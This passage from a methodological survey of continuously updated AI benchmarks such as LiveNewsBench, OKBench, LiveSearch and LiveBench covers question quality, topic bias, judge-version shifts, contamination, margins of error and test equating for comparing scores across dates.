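In practice, models will match the gold answers to some faulty questions, so the increase should be smaller. People should still recheck the old questions that remain after each update.

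Wang and colleagues say they don't update more often because generating questions is expensive and few facts on the web are new enough to use. They describe renewal as cheap in their introduction, but building the 800 questions took about 40,000 GPU hours, or 50 hours per question.

### OKBench's daily sets

OKBench can produce a new benchmark on any day. Its program collects articles published in the previous 24 hours by about 30 English-language news sources. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions per article and discards any that are unclear or refer to "the article". A typical run leaves about 2,000 questions. The run of 22 March 2025 had 2,350 and cost $4.21 in model fees.

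The three automated methods differ widely in cost, and human checkers found faults in questions from all three. The last column gives the share of items that failed, though the checks used different standards.

| Benchmark | Questions in a release | Cost | Failed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNewsBench, Zhang and colleagues | about 1,100 | about $700 | 15 |
| EvoBrowseComp, Wang and colleagues | 800 | about 40,000 chip hours | 12 |
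| OKBench, Li and colleagues | 2,350 | $4.21 | 8 |

OKBench's questions are cheap to produce partly because they are simple. Each comes from a single article, and GPT-4.1 copies the correct option word for word from the text. When Li and colleagues gave models the source article, most of those with at least 3 or 4 billion parameters scored between 90 and 95 percent. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 93.5 percent when BM25, a keyword search method, supplied three articles from that day's news. With two neural search methods, it scored 77.7 and 86.1 percent.

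Li and colleagues suggest that BM25 did well because news questions contain distinctive names and because the neural methods had been trained on other kinds of text. The way the questions were written probably helped too, since a model that writes a question while reading an article tends to reuse the article's wording, which makes the article easy to find by keyword. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions describe things indirectly, the neural method clearly beat BM25. Questions like OKBench's are therefore a poor basis for choosing a search method for real users.

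The answer options make OKBench a weak test of whether a model already knows the news. Without any articles, the largest Llama model scored 57.2 percent. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks one of four options at random for the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 57.2 percent implies a *k* of about 43 percent. This probably still overstates what the model knew, since background knowledge can help it rule out options. On RealTime QA, answer options raised GPT-3's score without documents from 15.3 to 44.9 percent.

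Recent news also leads to questions about old facts. A question in the March 2025 set asks when the boxer George Foreman, who had just died, was born. Kasai and colleagues found that 10 to 12 percent of RealTime QA's questions did not need recent information, such as one about the year Internet Explorer first appeared. They kept these questions because real users ask them too. A benchmark builder who wants to measure only searching would need to remove them.

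### What the news covers

A benchmark made from news reflects what journalists choose to report. Of the LiveNewsBench questions that Braintrust used, 24 percent are about armed conflicts and attacks, 21 percent are about law and crime, and only 1 percent are about science and technology. Since accuracy varies by subject, a quarter with many disasters could lower every system's score even if the systems hadn't changed.

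Accuracy also varied by language in the study by Suzgun and colleagues, where the six chatbots averaged 79 percent on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 89 to 91 percent on those from the other five services. The chatbots often relied on English sources for the Hindi questions, and these could give different figures. For example, one gold answer came from a BBC Hindi article that put Indians at 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources reported 10 to 12 percent.

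A system that gives the English figure isn't obviously wrong. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 33 percent of all errors to a relevant source with different details. If reliable sources disagree, the question should name the intended source or leave the figure out.

A benchmark can also favour systems that have access to its source. The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages, and some AI companies respect such limits more than others. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Claude still scored 90.4 percent, so most answers were available elsewhere. But a benchmark based on exclusive reporting would partly test which companies have access to that reporting.

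Benchmark builders can avoid the biggest stories. For LiveBrowseComp, people wrote questions that rely on facts from the previous 90 days. They started from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports results and earthquakes, with widely known events filtered out. Reviewers then looked for older pages and dropped a question if those pages could replace all the recent evidence. Obscure facts are harder to guess, which probably explains why accuracy without search stayed below 2 percent, compared with 3.5 to 21.5 percent on LiveNewsBench. But a benchmark of obscure facts is a weaker test of how well a system handles the news that most people ask about.

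### When the tested model's family writes the questions

A model may do better on questions written by itself or a closely related model, because their wording is similar to its own or because it makes the same mistakes as the question writer when reading an article. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the questions for Suzgun and colleagues and also scored highest, 0.6 percentage points ahead of Grok 4. That lead is about 13 of 2,100 questions, and Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading much into such small gaps.

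EvoBrowseComp has a similar pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the questions, had the second-best score without tools in both languages. In English it scored 6.3 percent, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.8 percent. The predictions of DeepSeek-V3.2 may have influenced the questions, but both scores are low and the two models may differ in how readily they guess.

In LiveNewsBench, GPT-5.1 writes the questions and carries out both final automatic checks. If it misreads an article the same way each time, the wrong answer passes. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 for the checks because other models often failed to work out the right answer and would have removed many hard questions. There is no clear sign that this favoured OpenAI's models. When all models used the same search tools, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 84.5 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 74.0 percent.

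A builder can measure this bias by having two models, A and B, each write half of the questions. With *s*(A, B) for A's score on the questions that B wrote, the combined advantage of the two models on their own questions is

[*s*(A, A) − *s*(A, B)] − [*s*(B, A) − *s*(B, B)].

Suppose model A scores 80 percent on its own questions and 70 percent on model B's, while B scores 74 percent on A's questions and 72 percent on its own. A's questions seem somewhat easier, since both models do better on them. But A does 10 points better and B only 2, an 8-point advantage for A that difficulty doesn't explain. None of these benchmarks reports such a test.

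### How quickly new questions become old

Once developers train a model on more recent data, it can answer from memory questions that were too new for earlier models. Braintrust's test from August 2026 gives an idea of how fast this happens. The table lists the accuracy (in percent) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on LiveNewsBench by the month of the event.

| Month of the event in 2025 | No search | With search |
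|---|---|---|
| May | 63.9 | 79.6 |
| July | 58.7 | 81.8 |
| September | 52.6 | 85.3 |
| November | 47.5 | 86.1 |
| December | 34.2 | 85.6 |

Search improved the score by 51 points for events in December but only 16 for events in May. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy without search was about 42 percent for November and December combined. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.2 had scored 21.5 percent on the verified questions from the same two months. How much freshness the questions lose depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 29 percent for May and 12 percent for December, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, averaged 2.8 percent over all months.

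Braintrust's 1,329 questions include only 1,129 different ones, apparently because the 200 verified questions appear twice. The duplicates give the last two months too much weight in Braintrust's totals, but they don't explain the trend across months.

GPT-5.6 Terra may have learned about the events from ordinary news, or it may have been trained on the questions themselves, which are public. Zhang and colleagues released the May to September questions specifically for training, so a model trained on them should do much better on September than on October. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.6 percent on September and 52.0 percent on October. Ordinary news is therefore the more likely explanation, although its developer could have trained it on the whole dataset.

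Reusing the questions can at least expose errors in the answer key. One question asks how many more seats the party Forum for Democracy won in the 2025 Dutch election than in 2023. All the systems in Braintrust's test reported a rise from three seats to seven, which is four more, but the answer in the key is three. A benchmark builder could have people review every question on which several unrelated systems agree with each other but not with the key.

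If each question is stored with the date of its event, anyone testing a new model can keep using part of an ageing set by selecting only questions about events after the model's training cutoff. All 340 test questions in LiveNewsBench's first release would still be usable for a model with a cutoff at the end of October 2025, but none would be for a model with a cutoff in January 2026.

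## Comparing scores from different dates

Suppose a company's model scores 70 percent on a benchmark's March release, and its successor scores 76 percent on the September release. The new model may be better, but the questions could also be easier, the answer key more accurate, the web pages more helpful or the judge more lenient. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audits the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress and treats every score as a product of all these conditions. In slightly simplified notation,

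*Y* = *h*(*θ*, *b*, *v*, *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*,

where *Y* is the score, *θ* the model's ability on the test date, *b* the benchmark, *v* its version, *p* the prompt or agent setup, *r* the computing budget, *j* the judge and *ε* random variation. A test with search also needs a term for the corpus.

| What can change | Example | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the company updates or retires it | use a dated version or a model with downloadable weights |
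| Questions | the new release has more about disasters | compare only the questions in both releases |
| Answer key | B replaces A as leader of X | use a key that was current on each test date |
| Corpus or web | a useful page disappears | use a frozen corpus, or test both systems on the same day |
| Judge | a new version accepts more answers | mark all stored responses with one version |
| Settings | the agent may run more searches | keep the prompt, tools and limits the same |

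The right way to apply a changed answer key depends on why it changed. If the correct answer itself has changed, a response from before the change should still be marked against the old answer. If the old answer was wrong from the start, the maintainer should apply the correction to both earlier and later responses.

Changing one condition at a time shows where the six points came from. Suppose the company marks the stored March responses again with September's judge and gets 72 percent, then runs the March model on the September release and gets 73. The new judge accounts for two points, changes in the questions, answer key and web together account for one, and the new model accounts for the remaining three. Changing the conditions in a different order could split the points somewhat differently, because a new judge may be more lenient toward one model than toward another.

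### When the judge changes

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral judge gave the same score to 93 percent of the proposals, although its written comments still differed between proposals.

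They recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all scores move by a similar amount, recalibration is enough. If the order of the proposals changes, the old proposals need rescoring. If a judge no longer separates good proposals from bad ones, it shouldn't be used. An audit of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of proposals can show which kind of change has occurred.

Comparing an answer with a gold answer is easier than scoring a proposal, so a question answering judge probably changes less between versions. Small changes still matter, because a judge that accepts an extra 2 percent of responses raises the score by two points. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, checking 20 essays was enough to detect four of five shifts between versions. Twenty responses are too few for right-or-wrong verdicts, because if a new judge changes 2 percent of verdicts,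 there is a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) that none of the 20 changes. With 200 responses, that chance is about 2 percent.

Using one judge version for years avoids these shifts, but the version may become unavailable, as one did during the essay study. Its knowledge also goes out of date, which matters under strict marking like FreshQA's. A maintainer who stores every response can mark them again when the judge changes. The maintainer also needs a sample with human verdicts, because two judge versions can agree and both be wrong.

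### How large a difference has to be

Random variation can produce a difference even if nothing in the table has changed. For two separate sets of questions, with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n*₁ and *n*₂ questions, the 95 percent margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

With 200 questions in each set, as in LiveNewsBench's human-verified test set, and 80 percent accuracy on both, this is

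1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.078,

or about 8 points. A rise from 78 to 83 percent between two such releases could easily be chance.

The margin is usually smaller if both scores come from the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions cancels out. Only the changed verdicts matter. With *G* for gains (wrong answers that became right), *L* for losses (right answers that became wrong) and *n* for the number of questions,

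change in accuracy = (*G* − *L*)/*n*,

margin = 1.96 × √(*G* + *L* − (*G* − *L*)²/*n*) / *n*.

If 20 of 200 verdicts change, ten in each direction, the 95% margin of error on the change in score is 1.96 × √20 / 200 = 0.044, or about 4 points. Two separate sets would need 640 questions each to give the same margin.

Neither formula accounts for a change that affects many questions at once, such as a new judge or a faulty search tool. The true margin is also larger if groups of questions succeed or fail together. For example, half of the LiveSearch questions examined earlier use price and volume records for Hong Kong shares, so one finance website going offline could change many verdicts.

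### The same questions two days apart

Wang and colleagues compared scores from two dates using LiveSearch, which keeps its questions and recomputes the answers. They marked stored runs of three models from 14 and 16 September 2026, each against the answer key for its own date. They left out 15 September because the tool for reading web pages was unavailable during that day's runs. The two dates had 85 questions in common.

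| Model | Correct, 14 Sept. | Correct, 16 Sept. | Gains | Losses | Net change | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 57 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 8 | 11 | −3 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 57 | 10 | 12 | −2 | 22 |

The net change is gains minus losses, and the turnover is gains plus losses. DeepSeek's score stayed at 67.1 percent, although about a quarter of its verdicts changed. It answered 46 questions correctly on both days.

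Kimi's accuracy fell from 70.6 to 67.1 percent, a drop of 3.5 points with a margin of

1.96 × √(19 − 9/85) / 85 = 0.100,

or 10 points. An exact test gives the same conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, 19 changed verdicts would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 8 about 65 percent of the time. The split would have to reach 15 to 4 before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5 percent level.

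Wang and colleagues also separated the 56 questions whose gold answers differed between the two dates from the 29 whose gold answers were the same. The table gives the number of correct answers on each date, with gains and losses in brackets.

| Model | Gold answer differed (56) | Gold answer the same (29) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 → 42 (+11, −5) | 21 → 15 (+0, −6) |
| Kimi K3 | 39 → 39 (+8, −8) | 21 → 18 (+0, −3) |
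| GLM-5.3 | 38 → 41 (+10, −7) | 21 → 16 (+0, −5) |

All the net losses were on questions whose gold answer was the same on both dates, although models might be expected to do worse where the answer had changed. DeepSeek had six losses and no gains, which would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. This is weak evidence because it is the most extreme of six results. The other two models also had net losses, but all three may have failed on the same few questions.

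Perhaps the search tool or the available pages were worse on 16 September. Also, answers described as "the same" matched on the two dates but could have changed in between. In the full set of 109 questions, four answers changed on 15 September and then changed back, so an agent that found the previous day's figure would have been wrong. Running each model several times on both days would show how much of the turnover is random.

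In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) used repeated runs to separate real changes from random ones. They gave each of 900 public test items 50 times to each of three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same settings. They counted an item as changed only if the share of correct attempts moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. On graduate-level knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 scored 2.3 points higher than GPT-5.4. It was reliably better on 8.2 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 5.0 percent.

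A new model version does get better at some questions and worse at others. But Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small models in which comparing single runs missed 42 percent of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25 percent of the rest as changed. A single run per date can be enough to compare total scores, but not to list which questions a model has become better or worse at.

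The marking rule can also create a difference between scores. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower under marking that ignored small formatting differences.

### When newer questions get lower scores

A model's accuracy often falls as the questions become more recent. One explanation is that its training data contains less about later events. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NEOQA* before building their own benchmark, which uses fictional news so that models can't know the answers from training on real events. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,548 multiple-choice questions from RealTime QA, dating from June 2022 to January 2024, and another 660 from the news quizzes RealTime QA draws on, dating up to September 2024. The model received no articles.

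The OpenAI model was more accurate on older questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply for questions from around March 2023, although OpenAI reported a training cutoff of December 2023. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the effective cutoff was earlier for some sources. On the latest questions, accuracy stayed above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, probably because common sense rules out some of them.

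Glockner and colleagues note that this experiment can't prove that missing knowledge caused the fall in accuracy, because the questions also differ from one date to the next. They still consider it the main cause, since accuracy fell over time for every model they tested. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one model explains the fall, but harder questions would also lower every model's score.

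Testing the same model with the relevant article is a better control. If accuracy still falls for later dates, the questions may have become harder. *Are LLMs Prescient?* reports that performance on Daily Oracle, a benchmark that asks models to predict events in the news, fell from 2020 to 2024 by about 22 percent on true-or-false questions and 11 percent on multiple-choice ones. Performance also fell in a reading test where the text contained the exact answer. The paper attributes these declines to models' need for newer training data, but later questions or articles could also have been harder.

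LiveNewsBench gives clearer evidence of why scores differ between dates. In Braintrust's test, GPT-5.6 Terra scored much lower on later events than on earlier ones without search, but somewhat higher with search. Harder questions would probably have lowered both scores, so missing knowledge more likely explains the drop without search.

### Running old models on new releases

The most direct way to compare two models is to run both on the same release. Suppose an old model scored 80 percent on the March release and a new one scored 78 percent on the September release. If the old model scores 74 percent on the September release, the new one is four points ahead, even though its published score is lower.

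The old model's score fell six points, possibly more than a recently trained model's would have, because the gap between its training data and the events in the questions has grown by six months. The fall therefore doesn't measure how much harder the questions have become in general. If both models can search, testing them on the same day gives them access to the same web.

Maintainers who want a continuous series need to test more than one old model on both versions of the benchmark. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends using a common group of systems. If their scores shift by similar amounts and their ranking is stable, maintainers can publish the two versions as a linked series, with the evidence for the link.

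Costa tests for a uniform shift by fitting a line to the systems' old and new scores:

new score = *α* + *β* × old score + error.

If *β* is 1, every system's score moves by the same amount. Otherwise, adding a constant to the old scores gives wrong results for the strongest and weakest systems. Costa calculated *β* for two versions of a test, run by the evaluator METR, that estimates how long a task a model can complete. For the seven systems tested on both versions, *β* was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a uniform shift does not fit well.

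The scale also affects the result. In another comparison of six systems on two benchmarks, *β* was 1.31 for raw percentages but 0.98 after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent departure from *β* = 1 would require testing about 23 to 31 systems on both versions.

Companies also retire their models, and then nobody outside those companies can rerun them. The common group should therefore include models with downloadable weights, which the maintainer can store along with the software that runs them.

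### Replacing a sixth of the questions

LiveBench, a benchmark for reasoning, mathematics and coding, keeps most of its questions from one update to the next and tests older models on the new ones. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace an average of one-sixth of the questions each month, which would renew the whole set in about six months. They replace mainly the oldest and easiest tasks. They keep 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and test them on about 200 questions a month, which limits the cost.

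Keeping most of the questions reduces the random error in comparisons. Let *T* be the number of changed verdicts among the questions that stay and *r* the number replaced. If accuracy is close to *p* on both releases, the margin on the difference is approximately

1.96 × √(*T* + 2*r* × *p*(1 − *p*)) / *n*.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, accuracy is 80 percent on both dates, and a tenth of the answers to shared questions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The margin of error for the difference between the two scores is then 2.0 points if all the questions stay the same, 2.3 if 167 are replaced, and 3.5 if all are replaced.

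White and colleagues reported that the first update added 90 questions, for a total of 1,000, and the second replaced 132. The rank correlation between successive versions was above 0.997, and the average score of the models included in every version fell by about 1.2 percent.

The correlation is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. About nine-tenths of the questions stayed the same in each update, and the models ranged from very small to very large, so most of the ranking could hardly have changed. Ranking the models on only the new questions would be a better test of stability. The small fall in average score may also mask a larger fall on the new questions, since they made up only about a fifth of the latest set.

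Close leads can easily change when part of a benchmark is replaced. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards and called a lead fragile if removing at most a fifth of the tasks could reverse it. Replacing a sixth of the tasks is nearly as large a change, although it would rarely remove exactly the tasks that favour the leader. Maintainers could report how often the top models change places when a random sixth of the questions is left out.

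### Test equating

Exam boards face the same problem when they write a new version of a test every year. They use test equating, which puts scores from different versions on a common scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the anchor linking the versions usually consists of items or examinees they have in common. Rerunning old language models on a new benchmark version is the equivalent of having common examinees, and it is much easier than with people because a model can take every version.

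A simple form of equating with common items compares models on the questions that two releases share. Suppose there are 50 such questions. An older model scored 80 percent on the first release and answered 39 of the 50 (78 percent) correctly. A newer model scored 76 percent on the second release and answered 41 of the 50 (82 percent) correctly. The newer model did four points better on the shared questions, so it would probably have scored about 84 percent on the first release. Its lower published score suggests that the questions added in the second release are harder.

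Fifty questions are too few to be confident that a new model with a four-point lead is better than the old one. If only the new model is right on four questions and only the old model is right on two others, the four-point lead has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 9.5 points.

Item response theory, the usual statistical basis for equating, uses the difficulty of each question as well. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

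*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is now the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting each release separately produces two ability scales with different zero points and units. The scales are related by

*θ*₁ = *kθ*₂ + *c*.

The analyst chooses *k* and *c* so that the curves of the shared questions match as closely as possible, then uses them to convert all the other questions and models. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) applies this to collections of test questions that keep changing, and excludes shared questions whose estimates are unstable. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, fit similar curves to 148 AI benchmarks and draw on work in educational measurement, including Stocking and Lord (1983) and Kolen and Brennan (2014).

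*Growing Pains* uses a related method to add datasets to a collection of language-model tests over time. It keeps 100 fixed anchor questions per dataset and its earlier difficulty estimates. In experiments with more than 400 models, it predicted full-evaluation scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to follow broad progress, but not to distinguish two models one point apart.

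Equating is harder to justify for models than for students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differs from the human test data the standard methods were designed for. For example, without search, a question about an event in December may be impossible for a model with a November training cutoff and easy for one with a January cutoff, even if the models are otherwise equally able. A single difficulty value can't describe that question for both models, so maintainers should not equate no-search scores across different training cutoffs in this way.

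The shared questions should also have stable answers, because a question's difficulty can change while its wording stays the same. "Who leads X?" is easy to answer when A has been in office for years, but harder the day after B takes over, because models were trained on text that names A as the leader.

### Why shared questions leak first

The questions that link two releases are also the most exposed to contamination. LiveBench keeps new questions private for a month and then publishes them, so the five-sixths of questions it carries over to the next release are normally public. Developers may include them in training data, by accident or on purpose.

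Contaminated anchors distort the comparison between releases as well as the scores on the anchors themselves. In the example with 50 shared questions, suppose the new model had memorized three answers that it would otherwise have got wrong. Without them it would have answered 38 correctly, one fewer than the old model. The calculation would then overestimate both the new model's ability and the difficulty of the second release.

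Keeping the anchor questions secret depends partly on the companies that run commercial models, because anyone who tests such a model normally sends the questions to the company. A maintainer can limit the damage from a leak by splitting the anchors into several groups and retiring each after a few releases. If the results from one group differ clearly from those of the others, its questions may have leaked.

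Old models with stored weights provide a second link. They cannot memorize questions written after their training ended, so this kind of leak cannot affect their no-search results on new releases. With web access, however, even an old model can find published answers. A maintainer who uses both shared questions and old models can compare the two links and investigate any difference.

LiveSearch can reuse its questions with less risk because many of the answers change every day. Developers can still prepare for a leaked question, for example by training a model to find the right financial website.

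### What a report should state

A score from a changing benchmark is only useful for later comparisons if the report includes these details:

- **Version:** the release of the questions and the date of the answer key. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, software for running the benchmark, lets the user select a release by date, such as 2024-06-24.
- **Test date:** the day or days on which the system produced its responses, which may be long before someone marked them.
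- **Corpus or search tool:** the name and date of a saved corpus, or the search product, its settings and any blocked websites.
- **Judge:** the exact model version, its instructions and the marking rule, including any tolerance for numbers.
- **Item identifiers:** the list of questions used, with the response and verdict for each.

The tested model's version, its settings and the number of runs belong in the same record.

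Item identifiers should not depend on a question's position in the file, which changes when the builder adds or removes other questions. Wang and colleagues calculate each LiveSearch identifier from the data request behind the question, leaving out the dates, so it stays the same when the daily job updates the answer. They allow a same-day ranking only if the question identifiers and the answer-key date are the same for all systems. Their identifier doesn't include the question's wording, so a builder who copies this method should assign a new identifier after rewording a question.

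Publishing the result for each item lets others count the items gained and lost between two scores, calculate the smaller margin of error that applies when both scores come from the same questions, and leave out any item that later proves faulty. Kasai and colleagues released item-level predictions for RealTime QA, so researchers can still make these comparisons even though the weekly questions seem to have ended.
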